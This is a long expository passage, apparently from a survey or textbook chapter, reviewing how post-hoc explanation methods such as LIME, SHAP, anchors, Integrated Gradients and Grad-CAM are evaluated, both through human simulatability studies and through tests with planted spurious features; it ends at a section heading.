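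Texts with missing words raise a similar difficulty. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that SHAP depends on masked inputs still being valid. Some language models have a special symbol for a hidden word, but others were never trained on text with hidden words, and their outputs for such text may reveal little about how they handle ordinary sentences. A dishonest developer can also exploit the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP use by building a model that behaves well only on them.

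### Anchors: rules that usually hold

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) sought explanations that make clear when they apply. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input and nearly guarantees the model's output. Among sampled inputs that satisfy the rule, at least a share τ, set at 0.95 in the experiments, must get the same output as the original. Sampling can only estimate that share, so the method accepts a rule when there is enough statistical confidence that the share is at least τ. Among the accepted rules, it chooses the one with the largest coverage, the share of all sampled inputs to which the rule applies.

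The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidate rules at each stage. It saves queries by concentrating them on candidates whose success rates are too close to tell apart.

For the applicant with all three features, suppose the method sets each feature outside the rule to yes or no with equal probability. "Steady income" alone leads to approval in only 75% of cases, so it fails. "Steady income and low debt" and "steady income and a listed postcode" both lead to approval every time. Each covers a quarter of the cases, so the method could return either. A rule can express the interaction that the linear fit could not, because it joins its conditions with "and". However, someone who sees only the rule about debt will not learn that the postcode can also secure a loan.

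Precision also depends on where the samples come from. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw them from real records. Suppose 96% of the people with a steady income in the lender's records have low debt or a listed postcode. The false rule from the approval letter, "the lender approves everyone with a steady income", would then pass the 95% test.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME using simulated users, who applied each explanation mechanically to new cases. They tested three types of model on each of three datasets, which covered income, rearrest and loans. Anchors gave the right output in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases they covered. Simulated users who applied LIME's formula to every case were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

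Anchors achieved this by leaving most cases unanswered, since the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of them. The researchers also simulated a more careful LIME user, who answered only when the formula gave a confident prediction. They used the test answers to set the confidence threshold so that this user was as accurate as the anchors. LIME then covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons. Real users, whom the paper also tested, could not set a threshold this way.

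An anchor is least useful near the model's decision boundary. When a model predicted a salary above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including the person's age range, race and occupation. The anchor showed that the case was borderline but applied to hardly anyone else.

### One view of many methods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME and Kernel SHAP both perform local function approximation, which means finding the simple model g that best imitates the black box f over some set of altered inputs. Each method looks for the g that minimises the expected loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), where ξ is the random change made to the input x. The paper fits eight popular methods into this scheme. They differ in how they alter the input and in how they measure error, for example by comparing the two models' outputs or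 their gradients.

"Local" therefore means different things for different methods. For LIME, it means that most pieces of the input are still present, while Kernel SHAP also gives a lot of weight to inputs with nearly everything missing. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input that stay near the original values, and it removes nothing. Anchors are not among the eight methods, but their results can overlap with those of gradient methods. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that anchors for neural text classifiers pick the words to which the output is most sensitive, after an adjustment that favours rarer words.

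Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the simple model cannot match the black box everywhere, then an explanation that works well in one neighbourhood must work badly in another. The lender's narrowest fit, for example, is exact for the applicant and all three single changes, but it gives −0.1 for a double change whose true score is 0.3.

They tested the idea on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 predictions, they changed the features each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the output moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and three similar methods did best. When they added a little random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best, so a researcher's choice of test can largely determine which method comes out ahead.

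Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that can at least recover the black-box model when that model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP do this for yes/no features, but for continuous numbers they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a score falls by 0.01 for every year of age, they report −0.4 for a 40-year-old measured against a reference age of zero. A reader could easily mistake −0.4 for the effect of one more year. Günther, Szabados and colleagues object in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) that such guarantees cover simple models, while people most need explanations for complex ones.

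### Tests against models with known effects

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explainers on more complicated models in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They generated 2,000 artificial models, each a sum of separate terms, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, so they knew exactly how much every term contributed to an output. They then ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other explainers with only black-box access to the models.

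All five explainers became less accurate as the models gained more features, more interactions, and interactions among more features at once. Kernel SHAP was the most accurate. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, and the absence of those cases from the comparison sometimes made it seem to improve as features were added.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models and neural networks on real data. The table shows the average error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation divides credit in the right proportions and 1 when it is unrelated to the truth.

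| Data | Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | Additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (home loans) | Additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (home loans) | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

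How well an explainer predicted the model's output was an unreliable guide to these errors, because a surrogate can match the output while crediting the wrong features. The researchers added up the contributions each explainer assigned to the features to get a prediction, then compared it with the model's output. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between predicting well and crediting the right features ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

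Kernel SHAP's tiny errors need careful reading because the benchmark's scoring favors it. When a model contains an interaction, the benchmark adds up the explainer's values for all the features involved and compares only the total with the truth. In the lender example, SHAP's 0.5 for income and 0.2 for low debt add up to 0.7, the same total as the true 0.3 + 0.4. SHAP would therefore get a perfect score for the explanation that misled the reader about taking on debt.

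Exact interventional Shapley values would always get a perfect score, since they give the right total for each separate group of features. Kernel SHAP's growing errors on the artificial models must therefore come from approximating those values. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that uses conditional values, did worse than the ordinary version. The scoring may explain this too, because SHAPR shares credit between correlated features that belong to different terms.

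The same property of the scoring limits what the benchmark can test. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, that the comparison becomes trivial when a single interaction involves every feature, as in most deep neural networks. The neural networks in the table avoided this problem because the researchers built them as sums of smaller networks that each used only some of the features.

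## Whether explanations help people predict a model

The simulated users who tested anchors applied every explanation mechanically, but real people misread explanations, forget them and have their own opinions about the right answer. Researchers use simulation tests to find out whether explanations help real people. In these tests, people study some of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs for other inputs. The simulatability gain is how much better they predict with explanations than without. A badly designed test can show a gain even when people learned nothing from the explanations.

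### How a test can flatter an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran the first simulation tests to combine four precautions. They measured a baseline without explanations, tested people on cases other than the explained ones, balanced the model's right and wrong outputs, and required an answer to every question. Leaving out any of these precautions can inflate the result.

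People can predict many of a model's outputs without explanations. The lender declines five of the eight kinds of applicant, so someone who always answers "decline" is right for 62.5% of them. If people who saw explanations scored 70%, they could have got most of that score without the explanations. To show how much the explanations helped, a study also needs a baseline in which people see the same examples and outputs but no explanations.

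An explanation of the case people are asked to predict can reveal the model's output. LIME, for instance, includes its own estimate of that output. Attributions alone can also be enough. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs from five features. All of those who saw signed attributions ended up adding up the attribution bars on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. This works because attributions are meant to add up to the output, and people can do it without knowing how the model treats any feature.

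People can also predict a model's outputs well by knowing the subject. Hase and Bansal's income model was right 83% of the time, so a participant who knew everyone's true income could have predicted 83% of its outputs without learning anything about it. If the model is wrong in half of the test cases, that participant scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

Finally, letting people skip questions favours narrow explanations. Anchors did so well with simulated users partly because those users left most cases unanswered.

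### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and one that used a table of personal details to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each student worked with one kind of explanation and one kind of data, and ten returned for another combination. After excluding three people, the researchers had 2,166 responses.

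Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested a "decision boundary" method, which lists edits that would eventually flip the output, and a "prototype" method, which shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar. It also tested a composite explanation that combined all four.

In the simulation task, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual task, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The alteration changed the output in half of the cases.

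The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The first two columns combine both tasks, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Simulation | Counterfactual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
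| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's 11.3 points on tabular data and the prototype method's 9.5 points on the counterfactual task. The margins of error are roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may help too. But among 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one should look significant by chance even if no explanation helps. The prototype result is also weak evidence about post-hoc explanations, because that method is a separate neural network that produces its own explanations as it classifies.

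Students rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether the students would answer the counterfactual question correctly. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the best rated but brought no clear gain in accuracy.

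Later researchers have continued to use the counterfactual test. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' explanations of their own answers.

### Showing people the model itself

Explanations might fail because they misdescribe the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled this out by showing people the model itself. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all versions of the model made the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came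 from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature model's weights guessed worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. The researchers singled out the eight-weight group only after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

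People guessed the two-feature model's predictions more accurately, but they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their own estimates. People who saw the model's weights were also less likely to correct its inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

### Heat maps of wolves, leaves and foxes

In Hase and Bansal's study, the same students predicted the model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objects that practice alone could have raised the second score. But practice should have raised scores for all five explanation methods, and several barely changed.

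Colin and colleagues avoided the problem in their own image experiments, with 1,150 participants, by assigning each person to only one condition. They also added a control group that saw heat maps of whatever stood out in the image, made without using the model. These maps would also have helped if heat maps worked only by encouraging people to look harder.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group that saw no heat maps and combined the three rounds into one "utility" score. A score above 1 means the heat maps helped.

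| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict its outputs. By the third round, people with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people with no heat maps. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but significant gains. None of the methods helped with the foxes, which Colin and colleagues chose because the model often confused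 the two species.

The researchers then tried to explain these differences. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how far the model's score fell. Heat maps that were more faithful by this measure were no more useful, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful. The similarity between the regions highlighted for the two classes was a better predictor of usefulness. A heat map shows which regions affected the model's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. If it highlights snow, a person can work out the rule, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, they still don't know which feature of the ears matters. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on three sets of images, only one of which produced a clear failure.

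### How correct a heat map has to be

The methods that Colin and colleagues compared also differed in appearance and complexity, so the results can't isolate the effect of an explanation's correctness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only correctness. They generated curves of 200 points by adding a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, to a random line. A simulated AI labelled curves with an added peak "Class A" and curves with an added valley "Class B". The random line already had peaks and valleys, so people needed a heat map to know which one determined the class.

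The labels didn't come from a trained model, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heat map looked like. They made less correct ones by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps of one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without answers. The heat maps stayed on screen during the test, but they marked only the location, so they didn't reveal whether the answer was a peak or a valley.

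| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and the drop from 85% to 70% correctness was also significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

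People's accuracy hardly fell when the correctness of the heat maps dropped from 70% to 55%, which Baer and colleagues take as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. A simpler reason may be that people with 70% correct heat maps were already only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The averages also don't show how divided the participants were. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the test questions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heat maps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. A 70% correct heat map still covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule might often have found the answer. The misplaced highlighting probably lowered scores mainly by making the rule harder to discover during practice.

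Even people who predicted the AI well often couldn't say what it was using. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it. People's confidence was an even less reliable guide to their understanding. Among those shown heat maps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct ones.

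Everyone in the study saw some kind of heat map, so we can't tell from the results whether the poor heat maps misled people or failed to help them.

### Replacing people with programs

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so most cover only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening explanations with simulated users, called SimEvals, before testing them on people. Each example contains what a participant would see, such as a person's details and a SHAP explanation, and the right answer to the question. A machine-learning program trains on some of the examples and answers the rest. If an explanation doesn't improve the program's accuracy, it probably contains little that a person could use.

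The table compares the program, trained on the most data the researchers gave it, with people. The counterfactual question was whether the output would rise if one feature increased. The last task was to detect whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with an average value.

| Task | Information shown | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
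| Simulation | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual task | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual task | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual task | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Finding the data fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Finding the data fault | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the program did much better with one explanation than another, people did too. People's results matched the program's less closely when the differences were small. For example, SHAP slightly helped the program on the counterfactual task but did not help people. The program was also much more accurate than people, so Chen and colleagues warn against using its accuracy to forecast theirs. They recommend using it only to choose which explanations to test on people.

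The agreement on simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. The program saw an explanation of each test case, and a LIME explanation nearly reveals the answer. The human figures come from Hase and Bansal's study, in which students saw no explanations of the test cases in the simulation task. Those figures also combine results from the simulation and counterfactual tasks.

Nofshin and colleagues made their simulated users more like people by limiting how much information they could process. Their program was a decision tree at most two splits deep, with numbers rounded to one significant figure. A version that used only the two largest attributions was still the closest match to the real participants who performed best.

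Other researchers use language models as simulated users. *ConSim* (2025) describes them as an inexpensive first approximation that can't replace studies of people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that the language models' predictions can depend little on the explanations. The researchers gave small language models the names of the categories, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. On several datasets, the language models still matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs, although the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, so using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs had not removed the advantage of knowing the subject. Adding explanations usually changed the score only a little.

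One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn what they mean. With these labels, Poché and colleagues found that a worthless explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such an explanation as a check and testing more of the classifier's mistakes.

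### When explanations help prediction

Explanations help most when they reveal a rule that people wouldn't have guessed and can recognise in the next case. Most people wouldn't expect a wolf detector to rely on snow, but once told, they can easily check a new photograph for it. Poché and colleagues' results with simulated users fit this pattern. Explanations improved predictions most clearly for texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the subject helped less.

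The explanation also has to be short enough to use. Eight correct weights were harder to use than two, and Nofshin and colleagues found that the value of leaving out minor features depends on how much a person can take in. Baer and colleagues showed that correctness matters too, but more than half of the people given perfect heat maps still scored below 80%.

Many explanations fail to help people predict a model because they don't carry over to the next case. One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews began "A bittersweet film", and the model labelled it positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. The anchor for the original review was the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered one. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, including the three that changed, so its weights didn't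 indicate that changing those words would flip the output. Only 7 of the 13 answers students gave after seeing explanations were right. Both methods had described the original review, but the students needed to know which of its words the positive label depended on.

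## Whether a heat map shows what the model used

Colin and colleagues' heat maps helped people predict a wolf detector's output by highlighting snow. Engineers and doctors often also want to use heat maps to check that a model relies on the right parts of an image, such as the lungs in an X-ray rather than the hospital's label in the corner. This check works only if the model's output depends on the highlighted regions.

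### How three common heat maps work

An image classifier gives each possible label a score, S. The simplest heat map is the gradient of that score, ∂S/∂xᵢ, for every pixel xᵢ. A pixel is bright on the map if a slight change to it would change the score a lot.

We can apply this to the lender's formula by treating the three yes/no answers as numbers between 0 and 1. For the applicant with a steady income, low debt and a listed postcode, the gradient is 0.7 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.1 for the postcode. Each number is exactly how much the score would fall if that answer alone changed to no. The decision has no useful gradient, because it jumps from decline to approve at a score of 0.55 and is flat everywhere else.

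Scores can be flat too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without that input. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image x′ to the real image x:

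IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The reference is usually a black image, so raising α from 0 to 1 brightens the picture from black to normal. In practice, software averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the way. The values for all the pixels should add up to S(x) − S(x′), so users can check whether they have used enough points.

For the same applicant, with a reference who answers no to everything, the gradient for income is 0.3 + 0.4α, which averages 0.5. The gradient for debt is 0.4α, which averages 0.2, and the gradient for postcode stays at 0.1. These averages happen to equal the applicant's Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference is 0 for both, Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole score, while Shapley values give each input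 half.

Integrated Gradients can also miss pixels that affect the score. With a black reference, a black pixel always gets zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model depends on that pixel being black. A fully bright pixel gets zero if brightening it from black first raises the score and then lowers it back to where it started, although dimming the pixel slightly would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for flexible enough models, the method can do no better than guessing at whether a feature such as an X-ray's watermark affects the output.

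*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a third kind of map, for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every number in every grid.
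3. Average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid: wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions in the grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and replace negative totals with zero: map = max(0, Σ wₖAᵏ).
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

The grids are much coarser than the image, so the map shows a blurry region instead of individual pixels.

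The tests below also cover two other methods. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but drops negative values as it passes back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Occlusion (covering patches of the image), LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs for altered images |
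| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradients of the score with respect to the pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | The same gradients, at 20 to 300 versions of the image |
| Grad-CAM | The last convolutional layer's grids, and gradients with respect to them |
| Guided Backpropagation, LRP | Every layer, with a modified backward pass |

Someone who sees only a model's precise scores could estimate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but this would take 10,000 extra queries for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. The best-known heat maps are therefore mostly tools for a model's owner. They explain black boxes that are too complicated to follow, but are of little use to an outsider when the model's workings are secret.

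### The argument for checking a model by its heat map

The argument for the check is that a heat map shows what the model used, so a person can compare that with what should matter, and a mismatch exposes a fault.

The argument depends on the first premise, that a heat map shows what the model used. An inspector may reject a sound model if the map highlights something the model ignores, or pass a faulty one if the map misses something the model uses. Even an accurate map shows only the location of what the model used, as with the foxes' ears.

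### The watermark on the horse photographs

The argument worked well in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the local patterns in an image. Their average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was almost the same on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

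The researchers used LRP to make heat maps for both models. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

The researchers then removed the watermark from a horse picture, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car, the model labelled the car a horse. Removing the watermark hardly changed the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the older model's reliance on the watermark "Clever Hans" behaviour. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on the facial expressions of the people questioning it.

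The heat map led the researchers to suspect the watermark, but only the edits proved that it could change the label. This heat map was also easy to interpret because the watermark sat in a corner, away from the horse, and was obviously irrelevant.

The neural network had a fault that was harder to spot. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only after a program called SpRAy sorted the same maps into groups with similar patterns.

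### Scrambling the model's weights

A heat map that reflects what a model has learned should change if someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a model. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not apply to new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so its map looked reasonable even though the network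 had learned nothing about digits.

The result for Integrated Gradients, whose values can be positive or negative, depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they ignored the signs, the ranking of the pixels stayed similar after randomisation, and the outline of a bird was still visible on the map. The method multiplies gradients by the picture, so even random gradients give a noisy copy of it. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients after randomising only the last layer.

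Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to another measure in the study, the structural similarity index (SSIM), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. Part of the formula is the covariance between the patches, which is zero on average if one of them is random noise. A map made of pure noise would therefore get a similarity near zero and pass the check. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from noise.

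Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark on the map. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps survived when every layer was random.

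Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggest why a correct heat map might look much the same before and after training. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. They made pictures that contained both a digit and another shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. For each network, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object it was trained to name, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network.

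None of these critics defends maps that don't depend on the model. Their replies limit what the check can show. A method whose maps stay the same when the model changes is useless for finding the model's faults, but maps that do change may still be wrong.

### Planting known faults

A more direct test is to build a fault into a model and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 methods this way, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient methods.

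To create one fault, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures with every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. To create another, they gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. They also showed pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the range of SSIM scores across the methods.

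| Fault | Maps compared | Similarity | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale backgrounds | The faulty model's map and a map of the background alone | 0.78–0.98 | The method found the fault |
| Wrong training labels | Maps for a picture after training with its right and its wrong label | 0.73–0.99 | The method missed the fault |
| Wrong kind of picture | Maps for clothes from a clothes model and from a digit model | 0.41–0.92 | The method missed the fault |

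Most of the maps put weight on the background, but less cleanly than the first set of scores suggests. The researchers built each target map from the method's own map of the empty background, so they were partly comparing each method with itself. With a fixed target that weighted the whole background equally, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

The failure with wrong labels may not mean the maps are wrong. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird could still be using the dog's pixels, in which case a correct map would highlight the dog whether the labels were right or wrong. The maps of clothes looked alike to the eye, but for most methods the two models' rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated.

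The researchers also randomised the weights of a larger network and again found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed. In a separate part of the study, 54 people rated faulty models, relying mainly on the predicted labels even though they were also shown heat maps.

### When nobody knows what the fault is

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows where to look on the heat map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the engineer doesn't know about the spurious feature. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays and identified dog breeds.

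In each task, the researchers added a spurious feature (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to the pictures of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the same feature to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it moved more than 85% of these pictures to the class trained with the feature, and required a sound model to move fewer than 10%.

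The next table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The researchers treat SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Task | Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
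| Bone age | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis | Ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the sound model than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model was using it. The edge-detector comparison suggests that the maps may have highlighted the tag because printed text is full of sharp edges.

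Pictures without a tag were no more helpful. They have no tag for a map to highlight. The faulty and sound models' maps of these pictures did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. But any two separately trained networks give somewhat different maps, and an engineer rarely has a sound version of the model for comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious features.

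The heat maps didn't reveal that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. A map that highlights the background doesn't show that the blur matters. Using TCAV, a method that tests whether a model uses a concept the user has chosen, the researchers detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. In the study's experiment with 200 people, participants who hadn't been warned didn't clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

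The discovery of the horse watermark need not contradict these results, although nobody knew about it in advance either. Lapuschkin and colleagues had pictures that contained the watermark and a second model for comparison, and they could test their suspicion by editing pictures. An inspector whose sample happened to include no watermarked pictures would have none of these advantages.

### Deletion and insertion tests

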